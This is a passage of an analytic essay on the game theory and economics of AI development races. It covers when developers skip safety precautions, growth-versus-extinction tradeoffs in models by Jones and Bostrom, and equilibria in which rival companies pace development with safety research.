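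### What one careful company can achieve

Even a company that would bear part of the harm may conclude that its own care makes little difference. Suppose that five careless developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 41%. If one developer eliminates its risk, the chance falls to 34%, so removing a 10% risk lowers the total by only about 7 percentage points. If each developer's risk were 50%, eliminating one developer's risk would lower the total only from 97% to 94%.

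Now suppose that any disaster costs each of the five developers $12 billion, and that perfect safety costs a developer $1 billion. At the 10% risk, a developer with four careless rivals cuts its own expected losses by about $0.8 billion if it becomes safe, which is less than it spends. The expected losses of all five together fall by about $3.9 billion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the same imbalance in systems of interacting AI agents, where whoever invests in security pays the full cost and gets only a fraction of the benefit.

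With four careful rivals, the same developer saves itself $1.2 billion by taking the precaution, so it does pay for it. Being careful is worth more to the developer when its rivals are careful too, which makes this a coordination game, and assurance that the others will take precautions could be enough. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares coordination failures in many fields, also allows that AI governance may be an assurance problem.

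By contrast, free-riding in the strict sense means that a company does less because others are doing more. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) has an example with two players and a shared system that is safe if either player's protective measure works. Each player chooses a probability x that its own measure works, at a cost of kx²/2, and values the system's safety at V. If V is half of k, each player counts on the other and chooses a probability of one third, which makes the system safe 56% of the time. If each player assumed it would get no help, it would choose one half, the system would be safe 75% of the time, and both players would be better off.

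Safety research that any developer can use resembles this second case, because one success can protect everyone. Releasing a dangerous system is closer to the five-developer example, since any single developer's failure can cause widespread harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that one company's strong security measures give limited protection if its competitors release vulnerable systems that criminals can exploit. Developers may therefore underfund shared research even when they trust each other, while their release decisions depend much more on what they expect rivals to do.

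### When developers care about the public

The people who run AI companies would be exposed to a catastrophe like everyone else, and many of them say they care about the public. Even a little concern can change the race. Suppose that s = 1.5, p = 0.4 and the harm to outsiders equals 100 times the value of the prize. As before, each developer gives that harm 1% of the weight it gives its own losses. Assume also that the public disaster is equally likely whether one team or both are careless.

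| Choices | Developer cares only about profit | Developer gives outside harm 1% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe, rival careful | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Both unsafe | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Careful, rival unsafe | 0 | −0.6 |

Concern for the public turns this prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A developer with a careful rival now prefers care when p is above 0.33 rather than 0.67, and the selection boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.47. But a developer with a careless rival still does better being careless, because the public faces the same risk either way. This is Tan's cancellation again, and it applies equally to a leader's fear for their own life. If one developer's care lowered the total risk, as in the five-developer example, strong enough concern could make that developer careful even among careless rivals.

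Concern can also make a race worse if each developer trusts itself more than its rivals. Tan calls the extra motive to deploy first a "saviour premium". In the earlier AGI example, a leader who thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% would value deploying first at $100 billion, because it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 10 percentage points. That exceeds the $10 billion cost of deployment, so the leader would deploy even if the system had no commercial value. Both rivals can reason this way, although at most one can be right that its system is safer. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. However, Anthropic's decision to delay its next model suggests that concern can also slow a developer.

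Well-meaning developers can also make mistakes. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning people can each act alone, so the most mistaken of them may decide for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be 41%. Caring more about the public would lower that figure only if it improved their judgement, for instance by leading them to share test results before anyone released the system.

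## When skipping a precaution leaves society better off

Counting harm to outsiders makes more precautions worth taking, but the slowdown from some still outweighs the damage they prevent. The case for leaving developers alone is strongest deep in the innovation zone, where the accident risk is low and precautions slow development a lot. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team three times as fast and the accident probability is 5%. In the short race, two teams that skip precautions then expect a combined payoff of 2.85 per round, compared with 1 for two teams that take them. A rule requiring precautions would therefore cut the combined payoff by about 65%. Han and colleagues find that welfare in their model is highest in this part of the innovation zone.

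Even the prospect of stricter law can discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. The figure doesn't show whether the lost inventions would have been worth their risks.

### The long race

In a long race, income matters more than the prize. Companies that sell AI products for decades while the final goal stays distant might be in such a race. Han and colleagues argue that teams in a long race can be too careful, and that a regulator should then encourage them to take risks.

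In one example, two teams share a market worth 4 per round, and precautions cost a careful team 1 per round. A careless team has a 10% chance each round of being caught and losing that round's income. Two careful teams keep a combined 2 per round. Two careless teams spend nothing on safety and collect 3.96 on average, because in 1% of rounds inspectors catch both and neither earns anything. If an accident wipes out their income with probability p, their expected total is 3.96(1 − p), which exceeds the careful teams' 2 when p is below 0.49.

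Yet conditionally safe teams, which start carefully and then copy their rival, spread once p is above about 0.25, whereas teams that always take precautions spread only above 0.56. Conditionally safe teams do well with careful rivals and lose very little to careless ones, because they drop their precautions after one round. When p is between 0.25 and 0.49, the population therefore settles on taking precautions, although teams would earn more by skipping them. At p = 0.3, two careless teams expect a combined 2.77, compared with 2 for two careful teams. Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking in this range, and find that weaker monitoring would raise welfare.

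The gain of 0.77 is only the saved cost of safety, minus the expected losses from accidents and detection. The market is worth 4 per round no matter how fast the teams move, so customers get nothing sooner. Precautions are also extremely expensive in this example, taking half of each careful team's revenue. If they took 5%, two careless teams would earn more than two careful ones only when p was below 0.04.

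Han and colleagues leave out accidents by conditional teams that have turned careless. Including those accidents in the payoffs also eliminates the range from 0.25 to 0.49, leaving none in which a regulator should encourage risk. The calculation also omits harm to the public. If two careless teams cause a public disaster with probability 0.3, the gain disappears once the damage to outsiders exceeds about 64% of the industry's revenue over the whole race.

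An industry may be better off without a precaution if the precaution is very expensive and an accident would hurt only the team that skipped it.

### What finishing a year sooner is worth

The case for speed in a short race depends on how one values time. Han and colleagues score payoffs per round, so in their model finishing 1.5 times faster is worth 1.5 times as much, which justifies an accident probability of up to 33%.

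Economists more often discount, which means counting a benefit as worth slightly less for each year it is delayed. At a discount rate r, a prize B that arrives after T years is worth B × e^(−rT) today. Suppose careful development takes three years and careless development takes two. Skipping precautions is then better for the two teams together when

(1 − p) × e^(−2r) > e^(−3r), which means p < 1 − e^(−r).

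At 5% a year, the limit is 4.9%. The original 33% would be justified only if the prize lost a third of its value with each year of delay.

The next table shows the highest accident probability that each time saving can justify, assuming that careful work carries no risk and an accident destroys only the prize.

| Time saved | Discounting at 5% a year | Discounting at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.6% | 1.1% |
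| 1 year | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 years | 13.9% | 25.9% |
| 10 years | 39.3% | 63.2% |

By this measure, a delay like Anthropic's six weeks is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the prize by about 0.6 percentage points. A smaller reduction is enough if the delay also protects outsiders.

Discounting shrinks the innovation zone much more than it weakens the temptation to cheat, which comes mainly from beating the rival. If careless work takes two years, careful work takes three and the discount rate is 5%, the dilemma zone runs from 0.05 to 0.68, compared with 0.33 to 0.78 under the original scoring.

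Scoring the prize per round is defensible, because a team that finishes early can start on the next project and so win more prizes over many races. In an endless series of races, again at 5%, careless work is worthwhile up to an accident probability of 35% if an accident forfeits only the current prize. If an accident ends the whole series, the limit drops back to 4.9%. Per-round scoring therefore suits setbacks from which a company recovers, but it badly overstates the value of speed when the accident is a catastrophe.

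A 5% discount rate may still understate what people lose by waiting for a technology that could make them many times richer or cure their diseases. Several economists have tried to weigh those larger benefits against the chance of extinction.

### How much risk economic growth can justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who acts for everyone and decides how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. When the planner stops, people keep what they have gained and the risk ends. It is worth continuing as long as

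g / δ > v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the hazard rate, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. Since 10% divided by 1% is 10, the planner starts. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. The planner stops when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ.

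| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption rises to | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The difference between the first and second rows matters more than the one-in-three gamble in the first row, which has attracted attention. A modest change in an assumption about how people value wealth lowers the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%. If the hazard rate were 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner would never start, whichever row is right, because 10 divided by 2 is less than 6.

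Jones finds a much higher tolerance for risk if AI also lengthens lives, because rich people still care about not dying even though they may care little about a bigger income. If better medicine lowered the rate at which people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying, from 2% to 1.5% a year, the future would be worth a third more to them. That would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 25%, even without any gain in income.

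A company applies a looser test than Jones's planner. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company whose rival stands still keeps developing as long as the proportional growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate. This rule has no equivalent of the planner's factor of 6. With growth of 10% a year, the company would accept a hazard rate of up to 10% a year, while the planner would accept at most 1.7%. So even if a calculation favours taking large risks for growth, it doesn't follow that companies will choose the right amount of risk.

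In Jones's model, the planner can only use AI or stop using it, and the hazard rate never falls. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds the option of pausing while safety improves. A 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing is worthwhile in some cases the original calculation had missed.

### Waiting in order to learn

Societies can also wait because they expect to learn how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model many sectors that could adopt a new technology while evidence about its misuse accumulates. In the model, the best path is gradual, typically starting slowly and then accelerating. Companies that ignore part of the social damage adopt the technology inefficiently. A single rule for every sector helps, but generally does not produce the best outcome. Quartz's *The economic case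 for slowing down AI* describes Acemoglu and Lensman's tentative proposal as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

They also find that faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption when the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A rapidly improving technology would do much more damage later if it proved dangerous, and most of its benefits lie in the future, so a short wait gives up relatively little.

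Gans points out that the case for delay depends on how people learn. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, and that it is worth 100 if it is safe and does 200 in damage if it is not. Adopting it everywhere now is worth 40 on average. If laboratory research would settle the question in a year, and waiting reduces the benefit by 5%, then waiting is worth 76. If only real use can settle it, people learn nothing by waiting, but a year's trial in a tenth of the economy, followed by general adoption if all goes well, is worth about 72.

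People can learn about a technology by using it, which favours adopting it earlier, especially if they can reverse the adoption. But a trial limits the damage only if the damage grows with use. An AI system that could escape and spread might do all of its damage during the trial, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

### When faster progress lowers total risk

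*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) questions the assumption that stopping technological progress is safe, because a world that stopped today would still have nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. If the hazard rate stays above some fixed level greater than zero, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero, and faster progress may make that happen sooner.

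Suppose that at the present pace humanity needs 50 years to get through a dangerous period with a hazard rate of 1% a year. It survives with a probability of 61%. Doubling the pace shortens the period to 25 years. What happens to survival then depends on the source of the danger:

- If danger comes from the technologies that already exist at each stage, the hazard rate stays at 1% and survival rises to 78%.
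- If each new discovery carries a fixed risk, the hazard rate doubles with the pace and survival stays at 61%.
- If hurrying makes each discovery riskier, so that twice the pace means four times the hazard rate, survival falls to 37%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind "state risk" and risks from the development process itself "transition risk". Wealth adds to the case for speed, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, much as pollution has in some countries. This happens only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough and governments respond reasonably well.

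Their result applies to an acceleration that brings forward every technology equally, including those that make people safer. In their counterexample, dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule. For one set of numbers that fits this case, the chance of survival drops from about 14% to zero. A developer that skips precautions to build more capable AI is much closer to this counterexample than to an equal acceleration, since it speeds up one technology by neglecting its safety.

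In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which it makes them richer but less safe. Whether AI development today is above or below that rate depends largely on how much of the risk comes from hurrying.

### When to launch superintelligence

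Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives perhaps the strongest case for accepting risk. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. With the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

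(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any x below 97% passes the test. If success added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. It is more useful to compare launching now with launching later, after more safety work. More people die before the launch if it is delayed, but waiting also lowers the chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's model sets the death rate until the launch at 2.5% a year, about three times the actual rate, to match an average of 40 years left to live. The table lists the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for several starting levels of risk.

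| Chance of catastrophe now | Safety work cuts it by 10% a year | The same, discounting future life at 3% a year | Safety work cuts it by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 4.6 years |

In the first column of delays, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19%. In the last column, it is worthwhile until the risk is about 3%, because each year of work achieves much more. The maximum risk is 97% in the simple comparison, but it is much lower once delay can improve safety.

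Bostrom also argues that safety work will go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing before full deployment. In one version of the model, the best pause is 1.3 years if AGI is available immediately and the starting risk is 20%. So even this argument for speed supports a burdensome precaution when competition may make it hardest to maintain.

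### Consent, irreversibility and future generations

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. But the patient agrees to the surgery, while a launch would expose everyone to the risk, including people who would refuse it. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people do. Age alone doesn't determine a person's view, though. Haggstrom was 58 when he wrote in *Full speed ahead* that accelerating AI in present circumstances is "abhorrent".

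The reply is that nobody has consented to delay either. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them would presumably have accepted the risk of launching. A rule that required everyone's agreement would forbid both launching and waiting. This is a good answer to the claim that imposing risk is always wrong, but it doesn't give a company the right to choose for everyone. If either choice imposes losses on people who object, that is a reason for a public decision in which those who object to launching and those who object to waiting both have a say.

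A second objection is that extinction is permanent, while a delayed launch can go ahead later. A calculation that compares average outcomes can miss the value of keeping that choice open. Bostrom replies that waiting also has permanent effects, because people die during a pause, a temporary pause may become a lasting ban, and development may move to less careful countries or companies. These harms are real, but governments can repeal a ban, while extinction can't be undone. That justifies giving catastrophe extra weight, but not infinite weight, since waiting carries some risk of catastrophe too.

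The third objection is that Bostrom's calculation leaves out people not yet born, and including them changes the answer a great deal. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks when to launch if the aim is humanity's survival. The downside of waiting is then the chance that some other disaster ends humanity, rather than the 2.5% annual death rate that Bostrom assumes. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, waiting improves humanity's odds until the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years from a starting point of 20%. Bostrom's calculation for people now alive gave a recommended wait of eight months.

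One reply is that people who never come to exist lose nothing. Many philosophers reject this, and Bostrom does not rely on it. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic worried that readers would treat a narrow calculation as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom answered that a view limited to existing people was worth studying as one component of ethics, but did not take everything into account. A better reply, which draws on Trammell and Aschenbrenner, is that future people also depend on humanity surviving its present dangers. If other disasters pose a 1% yearly risk to humanity, the best wait in Binder's model falls from 29 years to eight, when the remaining AI risk is about 9%.

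In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh argues that markets and governments are both likely to invest too little in preventing extinction, partly because future people cannot buy safety or vote for it. Government enforcement would therefore not automatically correct the underinvestment.

### One precaution and precautions as a whole

Someone who accepts a large risk from AI may still want most of the available precautions. In Jones's model, a precaution is worth keeping if it reduces growth by less than v times the hazard it removes. Suppose a precaution slows growth from 10% to 9% a year and halves the hazard rate from 1% to 0.5%. If v is 6, the lower hazard is worth 3 percentage points of growth, and the precaution reduces growth by only 1. The planner who would run AI for 40 years at a one-in-three risk of extinction should therefore keep this precaution.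 If it instead reduced growth by 4 points for the same protection, it would not be worth keeping today, but it would be once people were rich enough for v to exceed 8.

Precautions also overlap, which makes it risky to judge them one at a time. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 10% chance of happening. Two safety tests cost $1 billion each. Either one alone cuts the chance to 4%, and both together cut it to 3.95%. Once one test is in place, adding the other prevents only $0.5 billion in expected losses, so a developer can reasonably skip either test if it runs the other. But dropping both because each looks redundant would save $2 billion and add $60.5 billion in expected losses. An exemption from one precaution should therefore depend on which others the developer actually takes.

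Some precautions even save time. Bostrom compares launch decisions with and without periodic safety tests when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In one scenario, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results allow an earlier launch. The average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. Expected welfare rises in both scenarios, as long as whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on the results.

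## When two rivals slow down without a regulator

The planners in Jones's and Bostrom's models can wait for safety to improve without worrying about rivals, but a company that waits may lose its lead to one. The two profit-seeking companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, face this risk, but they can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. The teams in Han and colleagues' short race could not do this quickly enough to matter.

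### Speed, safety and shared danger

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between zero and one, and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. The safety level is the highest capability a company can reach without any risk of disaster, and it rises at a steady speed g, which is less than one. If g = 0.5, safety work keeps up with a company that develops at half speed.

Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing no faster than safety advances. Pacing is close to Amodei's September 2026 call to slow capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

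Neither company is in danger while the more advanced one stays at or below the safety level. Once it goes above that level, both face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate never falls as the leader gets further ahead of safety, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Only the leader's position affects the hazard rate, so a follower that races adds no danger until it catches up. If the leader pauses above the safety level, the danger continues until safety reaches the leader's level.

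Before a disaster, a company's own full-speed progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's lowers it at rate b. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a is larger than b, so profits still grow, at rate a − b, when both companies race. Their main example uses a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The model has no fixed unit of time, but if one unit is a decade, a company's own progress adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's takes away 10%, and the company discounts future profits by 30% a year.

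The hazard rate can change during a race. The effective hazard summarises it as a single number, the constant hazard rate that would make racing forever, starting from the safety level, worth exactly as much as it is under the changing rate. In the example, the hazard rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to the leader's distance above the safety level. Racing for one unit of time brings an 80% chance of disaster, and the effective hazard is 0.9.

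### The two cutoffs

Suppose the companies start level with each other and with safety. If both pace instead of racing, their profits grow at g(a − b) instead of a − b, but they avoid the hazard. Pacing together is therefore better for both when the effective hazard is greater than the lost growth, (1 − g)(a − b).

A leader that slows down alone gives up more. Its rival keeps advancing, so the leader loses b whether or not it slows down, and slowing down makes it lose the full (1 − g)a. Slowing down against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only when the effective hazard is above (1 − g)a.

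These cutoffs divide the possible races into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), universal racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so an effective hazard of 0.9 puts the race in the middle region. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 to each company, and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345. If the unit is a decade, pacing is worth 4 years of current profits and racing about 3.4. Both companies would rather pace, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race regardless.

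The middle region is (1 − g)b wide, so it exists only because each company's progress takes profit from the other. If b rose from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.1 and the upper one would stay at 1.0. Fiercer rivalry therefore widens the range of risk in which two companies would gain by slowing down together but may fail to do so.

### Why a leader may refuse to go first

Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader chooses the best time to let the follower catch up, which may be immediately, after racing a while longer, or never. Once the two are even, they race if they are below the safety level, pace if they are at it, and pause until safety catches up if they are somewhat above it.

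The leader therefore has to give up its lead to reach an agreement. In one illustration by Fudenberg and Koh, the leader is at the safety level with a lead of 0.1, or one year of full-speed work if the unit is a decade. If the leader starts pacing and its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The benefit of having slowed down then depends on what the rival does next.

The table shows the leader's expected payoff as a multiple of its initial profit per unit of time. The row for 0.9 is the paper's example, and the other two rows use the same formulas.

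| Effective hazard | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At 0.3, the leader does best to race whatever its rival plans. At 1.2, it does better to slow down even if the rival never does, because a short period without danger is worth more than the lead. At 0.9, the decision depends on the rival. Slowing down alone lowers the leader's payoff from 0.3448 to 0.3396, or about 1.5%, but if the rival slows down too, the payoff rises by about 7%.

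Because the leader has so little to lose, it should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace after catching up. With a lead of 0.2, the required confidence rises to 48%. With a lead above about 0.29, racing forever is worth more than slowing down immediately, even if the rival is certain to pace later. In the middle region, a company that is far ahead is therefore the hardest to bring into a voluntary agreement. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the safety level slows down however large its lead.

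These confidence levels are probably too low for real companies, because they are based on the assumption that the leader sees the rival's progress instantly and can return to full speed as soon as it sees that the rival hasn't slowed down.

Heads of AI companies have described their own position in similar terms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh report that someone at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their answers fit the middle region, although an executive risks nothing by saying that he would stop if everyone else did.

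### The threat of renewed racing

A company in the middle region may still be tempted to break an agreement. Suppose both companies are at the safety level, the hazard rate is 0.9 whenever the leader is above it, and each company must choose one speed and keep it forever. The table gives the first company's payoff.

| First company | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
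| Races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and the same is true throughout the middle region if the hazard rate is constant.

The dilemma disappears once the companies can respond to each other. If one starts racing, the other sees it and races too, so the first company gets 0.345 instead of 0.417. That is less than the 0.400 it gets from pacing, so it has no reason to start racing. Askell and colleagues described this effect of retaliation. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, objects altogether to the popular comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, the comparison fits only when the companies commit to a speed once and for all.

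Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result. Both companies promise to pace as long as neither has raced, and to race forever once either does. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. It makes permanent pacing an equilibrium if each company values pacing at least as much as racing, both now and at every later stage. If either company would prefer racing at some later stage, for instance because a more advanced system would bring far larger profits, it could not credibly promise to pace permanently.

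The threat also has to be believable. A company will carry it out only if racing is its best reply to a racing rival, which is true up to the upper cutoff in the example. Above that cutoff the threat isn't believable, but the companies don't need it, because each would rather hold back than race into a disaster, even if the other had just broken its word.

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can sustain permanent pacing. A company that races can secure at least the value of mutual racing whatever its rival does, and in this region that is more than pacing would bring. If the companies discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only equilibrium outcome when they start tied at the safety level. For a = 2 and b = 1, this requires the discount rate plus the effective hazard to exceed 5, and the example's discount rate of 3 is too low. At that rate, other patterns of development might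 also be equilibrium outcomes, but permanent pacing would not.

Cooperation between the companies can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in the middle region in which the companies take turns, with one racing above the safety level while the other waits. The same threat of renewed racing keeps both companies in this arrangement, which is riskier than pacing but earns them more. It works only if a company's own progress raises its profit faster than discounting and the hazard reduce it, which is not the case in the main example. An outsider therefore could not conclude that two companies were developing safely just because they were keeping an agreement.

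A threat can also weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause agreed between two countries that keep adding computing power. The more they have, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can pull ahead, and the less time the other has to respond. With one set of assumed costs and values, the agreement can hold for about 19 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32. These figures depend on the assumptions, but they give a reason to build stronger monitoring into a long pause from the start.

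### When a company cannot restart

The threat of renewed racing works only if companies can speed up again. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider the opposite case, in which a company that stops dismantles its teams and infrastructure and can never resume. In this model, danger comes only from development, so the danger ends when both companies have stopped.

The companies can still restrain themselves if they see each other's decisions immediately. When one stops, its rival becomes the only source of danger, and if the hazard rate is high enough, the rival then prefers to stop too. In one example, a company whose rival never got started would stop at a technology level of 1.9, where the hazard rate is 0.43. Two active rivals may continue to a level of 3.5, but no further in any equilibrium. The hazard rate there is 0.80, almost twice as high.

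*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* uses similar reasoning to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster in every equilibrium, provided that developing safely is more than half as fast as developing at full speed and the companies discount the future enough. A company can always pause and rely on its rival's wish to survive. This guarantees it a minimum payoff, and any equilibrium with too much danger would leave at least one company below that minimum. Both arguments hold even if the companies don't like or trust each other, or care about anyone else.

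### Whether one company's restraint spreads

Researchers disagree about how much a single company can achieve by slowing down first. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which rivals also slow down when one company credibly commits to slower, safer development. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic was more pessimistic, arguing that a pause by one company would change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

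Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a case between these views. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others also slow down, but by less, and most of the benefit is lost.

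The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. The comparison with Fudenberg and Koh is still useful because Gan's developers set their research shares only once. None of them can promise to slow down if the others do, or threaten to speed up if they don't, so they need a rule that binds them all to reach the slower pace.

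In the middle region of the two-company model, a leader's slowdown gives the follower a chance to catch up, after which the companies could either pace or race. The leader has to persuade the follower that pacing comes next, for example by publishing the conditions under which it would speed up again. An unexplained pause would give the follower the same chance to catch up but much less information about what the leader wants.

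### Faster safety work and patience

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because companies give up less growth by staying at the safety level. Suppose g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the main example. A racing leader then pulls away from the safety level more slowly, which cuts the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.45. On its own, this would make racing more attractive. But the cutoffs fall proportionally more, from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4, so the race moves from the middle region to the one where universal racing is not an equilibrium.

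Better safety work does not always rule out universal racing. If the hazard rate rose less steeply with distance, at 3 per unit instead of the example's 6.4, universal racing would remain an equilibrium however close g came to full speed. The companies could then fail to agree on pacing even if it barely slowed them.

Patience helps because the worst dangers of a race come late. When the discount rate in the example falls from 3 to 2, the later, riskier part of the race counts for more, and the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12. This is above the upper cutoff of 1.0, so a company that cared more about its distant profits would no longer join a universal race. If the hazard rate were the same at every distance above safety, patience would not move the boundaries.

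The model treats g as fixed, but a slowdown could change it. AI companies do much of the safety research themselves, and a company that slows down can move people into it, as Anthropic did. That would raise g and make pacing more attractive than the model implies. But if researchers learn mainly by studying the newest systems, as Bostrom expects, a slowdown could reduce g.

### When safety is already far behind

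Even where pacing is an equilibrium, the companies may never start pacing. The equilibrium strategy specifies what they do from any starting point, and if safety is too far behind, they race. Waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period without growth, during which their existing systems could still cause a disaster.

In the main example, two evenly matched companies will pause if they are less than about 0.65 above the safety level, and race forever if they are further above it. At 0.1 above, the pause lasts 0.2 units of time and they have a 94% chance of surviving it. At 0.65, it lasts 1.3 units and their chance is only about 7%. Beyond that point, they gain so little from pausing that they prefer to race and collect what profits they can.

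The public would see this differently, because racing forever makes a disaster certain eventually, and even a 7% chance of avoiding it is better than none. Outside enforcement may therefore be most needed where the risk is highest. The three regions suggest that high risk makes companies careful, but they are based on a start at the safety level.

### What an outside authority would have to do

In the middle region the companies already want to slow down, so an authority can concentrate on assuring each that the other will do so too. It could confirm how advanced their systems are, identify the safety level and announce a common date for slowing down. The model assumes that both companies know all of this and see each other's progress immediately. Delays in detecting a rival's progress make pacing harder to sustain.

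A temporary rule could also be enough in this region. If the law made both companies pace until they were level with each other and with safety, each would have a reason to keep pacing after the law expired, because the rule would have moved them from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one. If they were still far above the safety level when the law expired, they might go straight back to racing.

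Below the lower cutoff, both companies prefer to race, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. At an effective hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 to each company and pacing is worth 0.400. If this hazard rate is constant and one unit of time is a decade, racing brings a 26% chance of disaster in the first ten years, and disaster is eventually certain. By racing instead of pacing, the two companies together gain the equivalent of about eight months of one company's current profits. Harm to outsiders outweighs that gain if a disaster costs them more than about eight years of one company's current profits, even if the harm is discounted at the companies' own rate of 30% a year. This threshold would be higher if it included what customers gain from faster progress.

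Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find pacing easier to sustain if they took some of the social losses into account. An authority could make them take these losses into account by taking a share of the profits of any company above the safety level. At an effective hazard of 0.3, a levy of 8% would make pacing as valuable to the companies as racing, and the threat of renewed racing could then sustain an agreement. A levy of more than 23% would make a leader slow down even against a rival that always raced. At a hazard of 0.9, where the companies need only assurance, a levy of just over 3% would be enough to make the leader slow down against such a rival.

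## More rivals, hidden progress and different beliefs about risk

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies see each other's progress instantly and agree about how dangerous it is. Real developers have several rivals, keep much of their work secret and disagree about the risk. All three differences make voluntary precautions harder to sustain.

### More than two teams

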